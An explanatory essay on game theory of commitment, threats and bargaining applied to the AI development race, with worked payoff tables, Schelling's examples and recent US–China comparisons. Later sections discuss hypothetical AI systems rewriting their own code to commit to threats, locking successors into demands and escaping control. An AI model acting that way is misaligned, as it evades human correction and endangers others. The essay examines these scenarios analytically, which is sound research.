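# Commitment, threats and deterrence in bargaining, and in the race between AI developers

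## Bargaining, disagreement and the incentive to race

Parties in conflict often try to get their way by changing what the other side expects. For example, a union might name a strike date before wage talks open, or a state might move troops up to a border it claims. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can describe both moves in the same terms. Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) applied it to nuclear deterrence and everyday haggling, and over the last ten years researchers have applied the same tools to the competition to build advanced AI. Here, "developer" means a company that builds frontier AI systems, the most capable of their day, or a state that acts through such companies.

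Schelling stressed that bargaining mixes common and opposed interests, as Baliga and Sjöström (2024) recount in *Causes of War*. A buyer and a seller both gain from a sale and disagree only about the price. Similarly, because war is destructive, both sides would do better if they avoided fighting and the expected loser handed over roughly what the winner would have taken. Wars still happen, and the theory of commitment, threats and deterrence tries to explain why deals that would benefit both sides fail, and how one side can get better terms when they succeed.

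### Players, payoffs and life without a deal

A game has players, a set of options for each player, and payoffs. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player, counting everything the player cares about. If a firm cares about its reputation as well as its profit, its payoff includes both. A player's best reply is the option with the highest payoff given what the others do. For example, if everyone else drives on the left, the best reply is to drive on the left too.

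In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only their own choice. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, give the example of two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would each rather sit together than sit alone in their favourite. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, so the concept doesn't determine which one they will end up in. An equilibrium can also leave everyone worse off than some other outcome would.

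When players can sign an agreement, its terms depend largely on what each would get without one. Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) treated bargaining as a two-person game. *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* (Roth, 1977) restates that game as the payoffs from each feasible agreement plus one further pair of payoffs, the status quo or disagreement point, which is what the parties get if they strike no bargain. To use invented figures, if two companies can earn 10 together by sharing a data centre but would earn 4 and 2 apart, the deal adds 4, and an equal split of that gain leaves them with 6 and 4. If the stronger company then finds another partner who would leave it with 6, the shared data centre adds only 2, and an equal split gives 7 and 3. The stronger company gains from having this alternative even if it never uses it. It could also have gained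 by making the weaker company's fallback worse, which is how threats can affect the bargain.

In many conflicts the players move in turns, so they have to look ahead. *Game Theory* (Turocy and von Stengel, 2003) describes a technique for this called backward induction, which finds the best move at the last decision, takes it as settled, and then works back through the earlier decisions one at a time. Suppose a supermarket chain warns a newcomer that it will start a price war if the newcomer opens a shop in town. The price war would leave the chain with a payoff of 0, and sharing the town would leave it with 2. Once the shop is open, the chain does better by sharing, so the newcomer opens. The warning was a threat, which is a declared intention to harm another party if it does not comply, where carrying it out would also harm the threatener. The threat was not credible, because the newcomer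 had no reason to expect the chain to carry it out.

If the newcomer stays away and the chain plans to fight any entry, their plans still form a Nash equilibrium. Staying away is the best reply to a chain that would fight, and the chain loses nothing by its plan because it never has to fight. In 1965 the economist Reinhard Selten ruled out equilibria that rest on empty threats by introducing subgame perfection, which requires each player's plan to be a best reply from every point in the game onward, including points that play never reaches.

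### One race, three games

In this example, two developers, A and B, are equally strong. Each can either race, by developing at full speed, or hold back, by developing more slowly or more safely than it could. The payoffs below are illustrative and don't come from a published model. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

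If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. A does better by racing in either case, and B faces the same payoffs. In the only equilibrium, both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) traces it to the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher at the RAND Corporation in 1950. The name comes from a story in which the police question two suspects separately, and each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does.

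The table leaves out accidents. Suppose that two hurried projects create a risk of disaster that one alone would not, perhaps because a careful developer could still catch a careless rival's failures. Let each developer's expected loss be 1.5, as it would be from a one-in-ten chance of a disaster in which each loses 15. Subtracting this loss changes only the cell where both race.

| | B holds back | B races |
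|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Racing is still the best reply to a rival who holds back, with a payoff of 4 rather than 3. But holding back is now the best reply to a rival who races, with a payoff of 1 rather than 0.5. The game is now Chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. It has two equilibria in which one developer races and the other holds back, and each developer wants to be the one that races. In a third equilibrium, each developer chooses at random and races with probability two-thirds. Both therefore race with probability four-ninths, which is the worst result for the pair.

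Alternatively, one hurried project may be enough to cause the disaster, since a system that escapes its maker's control can also harm the rival. In that case both developers lose 1.5 whenever at least one of them races, and three cells of the original table change.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | −0.5, 2.5 |
| A races | 2.5, −0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

A developer no longer gains by racing against a rival who holds back, since racing brings 2.5 and restraint brings 3. Against a rival who races, racing is still better (0.5 against −0.5). Joint restraint and joint racing are therefore both equilibria, and both developers prefer joint restraint. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. With these numbers, a developer should hold back only if it thinks the chance that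 its rival will race is below one in three.

Who causes the loss matters more than its size. In the original table, racing against a restrained rival was worth 1 more than restraint, so the first racer must cause a loss of more than 1 to remove the temptation to race. Joining a rival who already races was also worth 1 more than holding back, so the second racer must add a loss of more than 1 to make holding back the better reply. In Chicken the second racer causes the whole loss, and in the stag hunt the first does. If each adds a loss of 1.5, holding back is best whatever the rival does, and the race stops without any bargain. In Abraham and colleagues' model, both countries suffer a fixed loss as soon as either accelerates, so the model can produce a prisoner's dilemma or a game like the stag hunt, but never Chicken. They note that a risk that rises when both accelerate would change the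 game.

### Threats, promises or trust

Now suppose A moves first, B sees the move, and A reasons backwards from B's best response. In the prisoner's dilemma, B races whatever A has done, so A races too. B may promise to hold back if A does. A promise is a declared intention to benefit, or not to harm, another party if that party complies. But once A has held back, B gets 4 by racing and only 3 by keeping the promise, and A knows this. The promise is therefore credible only if something changes B's payoffs. An enforceable fine of more than 1 on whoever races would be enough, and so might the prospect of many later dealings that B would spoil by cheating.

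In Chicken, the first mover has the advantage. If A starts to race and cannot turn back, B's best reply is to give way, and A gets 4. B would like to deter A by threatening to race as well, which would cut A's payoff to 0.5. But B would get only 0.5 by carrying out the threat and 1 by giving way, so A has reason to doubt the threat. Both developers therefore have reason to look for a commitment, which is an act that removes some of one's own later options, or makes them less attractive, so that others expect a certain course. Schelling built his theory of bargaining around such acts. If both developers commit to racing at the same moment, they both race and get 0.5 each.

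Openness helps in the stag hunt. If A visibly holds back, B does too, because holding back gives B 3 rather than 2.5, and neither needs a fine or a threat to keep to the arrangement. The 2026 essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, whose author teaches philosophy, argues that the difficulty is verification and assurance, because each side has to know that the other is complying. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, likewise call the race to superintelligence a "trust dilemma".

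Trust can fail even between parties that both want peace. Baliga and Sjöström trace this idea to Thomas Hobbes, who held that most people would stay peaceful if they could be sure of their neighbours, but that they cannot tell the few aggressors from the rest. The same reasoning applies to the numbers above if A believes there is a 40 per cent chance that B cares nothing for the shared loss and will race regardless. Holding back is then worth 1.6 to A on average and racing 1.7, so A races. A cautious B that foresees this will race too, and each will look like an aggressor to the other.

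The type of game also fixes the disagreement point for any talks about slowing down, because developers that fail to agree go back to the race. In the prisoner's dilemma, each gets 2 if talks fail and 3 if they agree to hold back. In Chicken, the disagreement point depends on who has managed to commit. If A has, A gets 4 and B gets 1 when talks fail, so A will refuse joint restraint at 3 each unless B compensates it. Joint restraint would still raise their combined payoff from 5 to 6. If they can make side payments and split the gain equally, both hold back and B transfers 1.5 to A, for example in money or access to technology, which leaves A with 4.5 and B with 1.5. In the stag hunt, failed talks may lead to 3 each or 0.5 each, depending on what the developers have learned about each other from the failure.

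People disagree about which table fits the real race, and different parts of the race may fit different tables. Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HARMBENCH*, link races for capability to the prisoner's dilemma, brinkmanship to Chicken and the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt. They had a language model match a public catalogue of AI risks to six standard games. The model found strategic interaction in 604 of 1,612 entries and matched each of those with three games on average. They had asked the model for every plausible match, so the average somewhat overstates the ambiguity, but it is still a good reason to specify who bears which loss before naming the game.

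### Who is racing, and why

Treating the race as a contest between two players is a simplification. Abraham and colleagues describe overlapping races among states, firms and researchers, each with their own incentives, but assume in their model that governments steer the companies. In the United States, a few private companies do the leading work. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American frontier champions and a changing group of dozens in China. Governments take part through export controls, investment rules and industrial policy. Roussel and colleagues point out that politicians within each state also have their own incentives, so a party that faces an election every four years may favour a policy that its country will regret.

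One motive for racing is the rewards of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Abraham and colleagues list influence over standards, new markets and military advantage among these rewards. They cite estimates that AI could be worth up to $17.1–25.6 trillion a year worldwide. These totals are a poor measure of the incentive to race, because much of the value would go to whoever uses the technology. The incentive depends on how much better it is to come first than second, and the United States and China may judge that differently. Abraham and colleagues mention evidence that the United States concentrates on building frontier models while China may care more about spreading their use.

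Fear of a rival's lead can make a developer race even if it has little interest in the prize. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that being "months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind". *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes this passage to dispute his conclusion. If Aschenbrenner is right, the 1 in the first table is far too high a payoff for the developer that holds back. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, argued in July 2026, after a strong Chinese release, that the United States must not slow development with excessive regulation.

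Small gaps strengthen both motives, because a short sprint can then change who is ahead. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, rivals are most tempted to cut corners when they are level. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the field, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. The newsletter ChinaTalk suggests adding about two months, because American companies often keep their best models in-house before release. Rankings also change quickly. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

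It is less clear whether the gap is narrowing or widening. In April Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* reported Stanford University's finding that the difference in performance had "effectively closed", with the top American model 2.7 per cent ahead in March. By late November the best Chinese model scored 47 on benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis's index, against 65 for the American leader, and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gave an estimate that the lag could grow to nine months. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method in a way that counted against Chinese models, so part of the drop may come from that change. Estimates in months are more useful to a developer deciding whether to race. A six-month pause would use up most of a seven-month lead if the follower kept its speed.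 ChinaTalk disputes that assumption, arguing that Chinese developers owe much of their pace to what they learn from American work.

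## How commitment wins concessions, and how two commitments collide

In Chicken, a developer that starts to race and cannot turn back gets its way, because its rival then does better by holding back. Schelling argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that in bargaining generally, a party can likewise win concessions by giving up its own freedom to concede. He reprinted the essay in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960).

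The idea came from talks between allies. Fontaine (2024), in *Commitment, Cold War, and the battles of the self*, traces it to Schelling's years working on the Marshall Plan and reviewing foreign-aid proposals for the White House. If American officials were free to accept any terms, their partners expected them to give way rather than break off the talks. But if Congress had fixed the terms by law and would not meet again in time to change them, the partners had to accept those terms or go without a deal. Fontaine adds that the tactic is harder to use against an enemy, who may not want to negotiate at all.

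### Giving up the freedom to concede

A buyer and a seller usually have a range of prices that both would prefer to no sale. At any price inside that range, at least one of them would concede more rather than lose the deal, and the other knows it. Schelling concluded that their interests alone cannot explain which price they agree on. Often the price is settled by a tactic he described as "some voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice".

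His main example is a house that is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000. The buyer could say that $16,000 is his limit, but the seller has no reason to believe him. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him, so he really would walk away. Once the seller has seen the bet, she can take $16,000 or lose the sale. Either way, the buyer doesn't forfeit the $5,000.

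Schelling also saw that the seller might get the bet cancelled. The third person will get nothing if the house sells for $16,000, so he would gain by accepting even a small sum from her to cancel it. The buyer would then no longer be committed. He could make this harder by betting with many people, since the seller would have to find and persuade all of them. In general, a commitment is weak if whoever can cancel it is willing to do so.

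Real commitments are usually less tidy. A union leader who wants a wage of $2 and expects an offer of $1.60 may tell the members beforehand that the company can afford $2, and that only an incompetent negotiator would fail to get close to it. Management then knows that the leader can't accept much less without losing the job or control of the members. An insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a driver can, because it has a reputation to protect in later accidents. Seeming mad can also help. In Schelling's example, a man who threatens to stab himself on a stranger's porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot.

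Many of these commitments leave a way out. If the two sides can replace part of the wage with benefits whose equivalent in wages nobody can work out, the union leader can accept less without visibly retreating. This makes a deal easier, but if management expects it to happen, it will take the original demand less seriously.

### Visible, binding and first

A commitment works only if the rival knows about it, the party that made it can't easily undo it, and the rival hasn't already made its own. Chicken shows what happens when one of these conditions fails. In the version above, a developer gets 4 by racing alone, 3 if both hold back, 1 by holding back while the other races, and 0.5 if both race.

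Suppose A has committed to racing but B doesn't know it. B will race if it thinks the chance that A races is below two-thirds, and both will then get 0.5. A should therefore make sure that B knows about the commitment, like a driver who checks that the other driver is looking before throwing the steering wheel out of the window. This need for openness is awkward for developers that prefer to keep their plans secret. Schelling noted that secrecy can also serve as a defence. If one side plans to stake its public reputation on a demand, the other can insist on private talks, so that nobody outside would notice a retreat.

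Now suppose B sees A's commitment, but A can still stop. If B races anyway, A gets 0.5 by carrying on and 1 by backing down. A will therefore back down unless doing so carries a penalty of more than 0.5, and B knows this. A press statement in which a company vows to develop at full speed would probably not create a large enough penalty, because the company can quickly withdraw it. The penalty might be large enough if investors had put in money because of the vow and would leave if the company broke it.

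The order matters because a commitment only works on someone who can still give way. If B has already bound itself to race, A gets 1 by holding back and 0.5 by racing, so committing to race would only rule out A's better option. Schelling imagined a society in which anyone could make an offer final by adding "cross my heart". When people there bargain face to face, the first to say it wins, but when they bargain by letter, each may sign a final offer before the other's arrives, and then there is no sale. The advantage may go to a party that everyone knows can't be reached, because the other side can't persuade it by letter to hold off and so must show restraint itself.

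### Capacity as a commitment

Firms can also commit themselves by spending money. In *Entry, Capacity, Investment and Oligopolistic Pricing* (1977), the economist Michael Spence argued that an established firm can keep newcomers out by holding spare capacity, which it could use to flood the market if anyone entered. In *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (1980), Avinash Dixit asked whether the firm would still want to flood the market once a newcomer had arrived. If it wouldn't, the spare capacity is an empty threat, so investment deters newcomers only when it changes the firm's best choice after they enter.

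The supermarket chain that threatened a price war illustrates this, again with invented numbers. The chain gets 5 if the newcomer stays away, 2 if they share the town, and 0 if there is a price war. A price war requires a new warehouse costing 2.5, which the 0 already includes. If the chain builds the warehouse in advance, it still gets 0 from a price war, but sharing the town now leaves it with −0.5, because it has paid for space it doesn't need. It would now rather fight than share, so the newcomer stays away. The chain then gets 2.5, which is more than the 2 it would have got from sharing, even though it never uses the warehouse.

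Computing capacity could play the same role in AI. Suppose A spends 1 on chips and power that it needs only for racing, and its payoffs from racing already include this cost. If A then holds back, the money is wasted, so both of its payoffs from holding back fall by 1. In Chicken, A now gets 0 if it holds back while B races, which is worse than the 0.5 it gets if both race. B can see that A will race whatever B does, so B holds back and A gets 4.

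In the prisoner's dilemma, the same purchase achieves nothing, because B races whatever A does. In the stag hunt, it leaves both worse off, because it cuts A's payoff from joint restraint from 3 to 2, which is less than the 2.5 A gets by racing alone. B can then no longer expect A to hold back. If A races, B gets 0.5 by racing too and −0.5 by holding back, so both race and get 0.5 each instead of the 3 they could have had. Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole drew a similar distinction in *The Fat-Cat Effect, the Puppy-Dog Ploy, and the Lean and Hungry Look* (1984). An investment that makes a firm more aggressive helps it if rivals respond by retreating. If they respond by fighting harder, the firm may do better to stay small and look harmless, which is the puppy-dog ploy of the title.

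Spending on AI computing probably binds a developer less tightly than the warehouse binds the supermarket chain. A developer that slows its research can use the same chips to serve its existing customers, or rent them to other firms. If A could recover 0.8 of its outlay of 1 this way, giving way in Chicken would be worth 0.8 to it, which is more than 0.5, and B would have reason to race after all. Chips also lose value as better ones appear, so the commitment weakens unless the developer keeps buying. Loans and long electricity contracts are harder to escape, and may commit a developer more than the chips do.

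Rivals also show little sign of giving up in response. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have stayed about seven months behind American ones since 2023, which suggests that American investment has not driven Chinese developers out of the race, although they might have moved faster without it. If each side treats the other's data centres as a reason to build more of its own, early investment speeds up the race rather than deterring either side.

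### When both sides try

In the cases above, only one party manages to commit itself. In 1982 the economist Vincent Crawford modelled a bargain in which both parties can try to commit themselves, without knowing whether they will succeed. As Baliga and Sjöström explain, an attempt succeeds if backing down would mean an intolerable loss of face and the other side realises this. Leaders can't easily predict how the public will see a retreat. In 1962 the Soviet Union removed its missiles from Cuba but left 15,000 troops there. Schelling thought either superpower could have looked like the loser, depending on how people interpreted the troops' presence.

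In this example with invented numbers, two parties have 100 to divide. Each can either wait or try to commit to taking 80, and each attempt succeeds with probability q, independently of the other. If only one party is committed, it gets 80 and the other accepts 20. If neither party is committed, they get 50 each. If both are committed, their demands add up to 160, so no deal is possible and both get nothing.

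If the other party waits, trying brings 80 with probability q and 50 otherwise, an average of 50 + 30q. Waiting brings 50, so trying is better. If the other party tries, waiting brings 20 when the other's attempt sticks and 50 when it doesn't, an average of 50 − 30q. Trying as well can bring 80, 20, 50 or nothing, with an average of 50 − 50q². This is better than waiting when 50q² is less than 30q, which means q is below 0.6. The table gives the average payoffs when q is 0.5, with A's first.

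| | B waits | B tries |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 50, 50 | 35, 65 |
| A tries | 65, 35 | 37.5, 37.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both parties try to commit, and each gets 37.5 on average instead of 50. A quarter of the time both attempts succeed and the parties fail to agree, although both knew the risk and neither wanted that outcome.

If commitments are more reliable, the game becomes Chicken. When q is 0.8, a party whose rival tries to commit gets 18 on average by trying too and 26 by waiting. In some equilibria only one party tries and they always reach a deal, but each would like to be that party. If nothing settles which one it will be, the remaining equilibrium is for each to try with probability 0.75. Each then gets 32 on average, and they fail to agree 36 per cent of the time.

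The threshold of 0.6 depends on the demand of 80. It falls to 0.2 if the demand is 60, and rises to 1 if the demand is the whole 100, because a party that waits while its rival commits then gets nothing, so it loses nothing by risking a clash. Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen found a result of this kind in 2008, in a model that lets the parties choose their demands. According to Baliga and Sjöström's summary, if trying to commit has a small cost, both sides try to commit to the most that an uncommitted opponent would accept, and conflict follows with probability q².

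Baliga and Sjöström study a version in which each side knows its own cost of attempting a commitment but not the other's, and find that a higher cost of war makes war more likely. An uncommitted party will accept worse terms to avoid a more destructive war, so a successful commitment wins more, and more parties think it worth trying.

One historical example of colliding commitments is the Ohio River Valley in the 1750s. The French and British governments sent expeditions and built forts there to strengthen their claims, without intending to start a war. But local commanders acted in ways that neither government had foreseen, the two sides' forces clashed, and neither side could back down. Agreeing beforehand not to use such tactics might not have prevented this, because the governments would have had to bargain over that agreement too, and could have used the same tactics to influence it.

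How often commitments collide depends on what each side knows. In Crawford's fuller model, each side privately learns how much it would cost to back down. Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, summarises one result: if high costs are unlikely, every equilibrium includes some chance of disagreement. This makes sense because a party is more willing to make a bold demand when it expects the other side to be able to back down. By contrast, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, point to models in which both sides know these costs and choose whether to back down. In those models, the parties typically reach a deal, and commitment affects only their shares.

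Commitments may also lapse. Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014), in *Tough negotiations*, model bargainers who start with incompatible demands and hold out until one side's commitment lapses. They lose by waiting, but the faster commitments lapse, the more equal the final terms are. If AI developers commit themselves mainly through hardware that soon goes out of date, they may be closer to this case than to a permanent deadlock.

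When more than two parties bargain, whether commitments waste some of the gains can depend on how many parties must agree. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* compares unanimity with majority rule when players can declare in advance that they will reject any share below a certain level. Under unanimity, there is always an equilibrium that wastes some of the gains. Under majority rule, every equilibrium is efficient, probably because the others can leave out a player who demands too much. If a pact to slow AI development needed every developer's signature, each developer would have a reason to hold out for better terms.

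### Commitment in the laboratory

Chlaß and Miettinen tested some of these ideas on 288 students in Jena, Germany, who worked in pairs to divide 12 euros. In the basic game, a proposer offered a split while the responder set the lowest share she would accept, which the proposer could not see. If the offer was below that minimum, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. If everyone cares only about money, the responder should accept anything and the proposer should keep all 12 euros.

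In another version, the responder announced a binding minimum before the proposer made an offer. This ought to reverse the advantage, because a responder who commits to 10 euros leaves the proposer with 2, the same amount he would get if the deal failed. Other students played a version in which both sides could bind themselves at the same time. Each student played only one version, for 16 rounds, with a new partner each round.

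Commitment helped the responders, though their demands were moderate. Their binding minimums averaged about 6.4 euros, and none of them committed to 10. By the last round, they earned about 2.3 euros more than responders in the basic game, which brought their earnings roughly level with the proposers'. When both sides could commit, almost everyone ended up demanding 5 or 6 euros, and clashes nearly disappeared. Agreement in the last round was about 26 percentage points more likely than in the basic game.

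Chlaß and Miettinen think the students cared about returning fair treatment and about leaving the other side a reasonable set of choices. An even split also gave both sides an obvious figure to settle on. Companies and states that disagree about who should lead in AI have no such figure. Every commitment in the experiment was certain to hold, so it didn't test what people do when an attempt to commit may fail.

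Other experiments support Schelling's claim that commitment wins concessions, but also show that people hesitate to use it fully. In *Pre-Commitment in Bargaining with Endogenous Credibility*, Chen, Wang and Zong (2023) let responders choose a minimum and a penalty they would pay for accepting less. Fewer than 40 per cent chose a penalty high enough to make the minimum fully credible, although proposers were more likely to give in to those who did. Chlaß and Miettinen also describe a 2001 experiment by Chaim Fershtman and Uri Gneezy in which one side bargained through a delegate whose incentives the other side could see. The delegate helped whichever side sent one, which is consistent with Schelling's remarks about insurance companies.

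### Committing before thinking

A party that studies its rival before bargaining may discover that the rival has already committed, and will then do best to give way. If it had committed before looking, the rival might have given way instead. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that this can push agents to commit as early as possible, before they have learned much about each other or thought carefully about their commitments.

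His argument concerns agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. He calls such agents both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and they give in to credible threats themselves. The outcome depends on the order in which the agents learn of each other's commitments, which may differ from the order in which they made them. The pressure on an agent grows when others can predict its decisions by examining how it reasons, because it can't bluff and they may respond to a decision before it makes it.

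In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems think for a short while and then alter themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One treats a demand as bullying if it exceeds the Nash bargaining solution, the split that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. The two rules often agree, but not always. To take invented numbers, suppose systems A and B have 100 units to divide, both get nothing if they disagree, and A has no use for more than 50. Nash's rule gives them 50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives A about 33 and B about 67, because the most A could get is 50 and the most B could get is 100. If A follows Nash's rule and B follows the other, each will see the other's demand as bullying. Both are then committed to fighting, though neither set out to exploit anyone.

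Kokotajlo considers the objection that a system clever enough to be dangerous would foresee this danger. He replies that the system has an incentive to commit before doing the thinking that would reveal it. Another objection is that people seldom make such drastic commitments. He answers that people mostly can't, and gives the example of a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. An AI system might be able to carry out a threat like that by rewriting its own code. It might also be harder to retaliate against than a person, and have less reason to protect its reputation.

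Kokotajlo described his claims as "vaguely stated and weakly held", and there are reasons to doubt that they apply widely. If commitments are never broken, an agent gains nothing by committing to demand everything from a rival that has already made the same commitment. Early commitment appeals mainly to an agent that expects its rival to notice and yield, and two systems with similar training may have little reason to expect this of each other. Agents could also resolve never to reward commitments made to exploit them. But that is itself a commitment, and it depends on how exploitation is defined, which is where the two systems in the example went wrong.

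### Conditional commitments and cheaper clashes

One remedy is to make commitments depend on each other. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, discusses this in its April 2026 research agenda. In the prisoner's dilemma, an AI system could bind itself to hold back if and only if its rival has adopted the same rule. Two developers whose systems follow this rule both hold back and get 3 each. If only one adopts it, that developer races and gets at least 2, as it would have anyway. A developer therefore never does worse by adopting the rule than by going without it.

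This works only if each side can check the other's actual rule before acting. Checking takes time, and in the Center's example of what can go wrong meanwhile, two AI systems each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of some resource before either can see what the other has done. The rules also have to be similar enough to count as a match. When the parties are dividing something, they also need to agree on which division counts as cooperation.

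Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, propose a remedy that avoids this last problem. In their model, each player sends a representative to play a game. By default, the players tell their representatives to do their best. The players can instead jointly tell their representatives to ignore some of their options and to value the outcomes differently. This change is a safe Pareto improvement if it is certain to leave all the players better off than the default would have.

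Suppose two states bargain through AI systems, and failed talks can lead to war. The states could agree to replace a real war with a simulated one and instruct their systems to treat the simulated losses as real. The systems would then face the same problem, so they should make the same demands and clash just as often. But after a clash, the states would accept the result of the simulation, and nobody would die. The Center compares this to single combat, in which two champions fight in place of their armies.

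The guarantee depends on assumptions about how the representatives play. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) gives two typical ones. Representatives never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the opponent does, and they play two games the same way if the games differ only in their labels. The paper also studies versions that rely on promises whose breach the others can detect by watching the game. One of these is disarmament, a promise not to use certain actions. This may suit companies and governments better, since they have no source code that a rival could read to learn their intentions.

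Surrogate goals apply the same idea to threats. A party designs its AI system to give slightly more weight to something new than to what the party really values. For example, a company might design its system to give slightly more weight to preventing the deletion of a meaningless file than to preventing damage to the company's power plants. A blackmailer would then do better to threaten the file. The system gives in as often as it would have to save the plants, so the blackmailer is no worse off, and if the system refuses, the company loses only the file.

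This works only if the blackmailer can confirm that the system really has the new goal and finds the file as easy to attack as the plants. The company also has to leave the decision to its system. If the company refuses to pay because it doesn't care about the file, the blackmailer will go back to threatening the plants. The Center suspects that surrogate goals may work only if a party adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. Otherwise someone with nothing to lose from the redirected threats could set the demands, and might set them too high.

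Anything that makes clashes less harmful can tempt the parties to demand more. In the division of 100 with q = 0.8, parties who can't agree on which of them should try to commit average 32 each. Suppose they add a fallback that gives each of them 20 instead of nothing when both commitments stick. If they kept trying as often as before, they would average 39.2. But with the fallback, each party does better by trying than by waiting, whatever the other does. Both therefore always try, and their average falls to 30.8, below the 32 they got without the fallback.

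The Center answers that a party should demand the same whether or not the other side takes part. But it is hard to prove what one would have demanded in a situation that never arose. Two parties may also prefer different safe Pareto improvements, and then they have to bargain over which to use.

The Center worries that developers could rule out these arrangements by accident. A developer might sensibly forbid its system to change its own values without human approval. But if a war between AI systems had killed everyone who could give that approval, the rule would stop the system from adopting a surrogate goal. The Center plans to test whether current AI models recommend such hasty commitments. It reports that in informal trials, models mostly reasoned poorly about safe Pareto improvements, even with plenty of background material.

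## How threats change a bargain

A developer that has committed itself to racing will race whatever its rival does, whereas a developer that makes a threat has to act only if the rival refuses its demand. Carrying out the threat would leave the developer worse off, which makes the threat hard to believe. If the threat works, the developer avoids that loss.

### Threats, warnings, promises and refusals

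Like a threat, a warning tells people that harm will follow if they do something, but the speaker would respond that way even if it had said nothing. Slantchev (2005), in *Bargaining and Dynamic Commitment*, points out that the United States doesn't have to persuade anyone that its army would defend California. During the Cold War, the United States also said it would answer a Soviet invasion of Western Europe with nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. This was a threat, because carrying it out could have meant nuclear war for the United States too. The French, among others, doubted that the United States would take that risk to protect them, and France eventually built its own nuclear weapons.

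Suppose B tells A that it will race if A does. This is a warning if the race is a prisoner's dilemma, because B does better to race if A races, but a threat if the race is a game of Chicken, because B then does better to give way.

A promise raises a similar doubt, because the promiser may gain by breaking it once the other party has done its part. This is why Schelling thought the legal "right" to be sued was valuable to a company. Without that right, the company couldn't bind itself to repay a loan, and few people would lend to it.

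A refusal to deal leaves the other party where it would have been if the two had never met, while a threat, if carried out, leaves it worse off. If A and B have 100 to divide and A walks away, both get nothing. If A also destroys something of B's worth 40, B ends up with −40. A refusal can also hurt the party that makes it, so it too may need a commitment, like the house buyer's bet.

### Why a costly threat fails without commitment

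Suppose A and B would normally split the 100 equally. A can do B 40 of harm but would lose 10 itself, and it threatens to do so unless B accepts 35. (These figures and the variations below are illustrative.) If B refuses, A can either break off the talks and do the harm, which leaves it with −10, or settle for 50. A would settle, and B can work this out in advance, so B refuses and the threat achieves nothing. B would have reason to believe the threat only if A faced a penalty of more than 60 for backing down.

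A has a reason to arrange such a penalty even though it will never want to carry out the threat, because a threat that succeeds does not have to be carried out. The methods that bind a bargainer to a demand can also bind it to a threat. For example, the threatener can hand the decision to an agent who is paid to carry out the threat and bears none of the resulting losses. Schelling suggested that a defence treaty with a weak nation can also commit a strong one, because the strong nation gives up an embarrassing freedom of choice.

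The threat also has to be precise. If it isn't clear what would trigger the punishment, both sides will later want to agree that nothing did. A threatener may therefore have to punish something visible, such as carrying a weapon, even if it only cares about the weapon's use. In 1950 the Economic Cooperation Administration, which ran the Marshall Plan, said it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to others. But it hadn't set a baseline amount for each country, so nobody could have checked whether it had raised or cut a country's aid, and this made its policy hard to believe.

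Small threats can be more convincing than large ones. A country that receives aid may not believe that a donor would end all of it over a minor misuse of funds, since that would hurt both sides. A threat to cut a little aid for each misuse is easier to believe, and the first few cuts show that more will follow. The threatener can also start the punishment at once and let it grow, like a landlord who shuts off the utilities instead of threatening to evict the tenants by force. Schelling thought a tactic of this kind persuaded de Gaulle's forces to leave a province of northern Italy in June 1945, after they had announced that they would treat any attempt to remove them as a hostile act.

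If a committed threat fails, both sides want to undo the commitment before anyone gets hurt. But they may not manage to, because different ways of undoing it lead to different outcomes, and they disagree about which is best.

### Nash's model of threats

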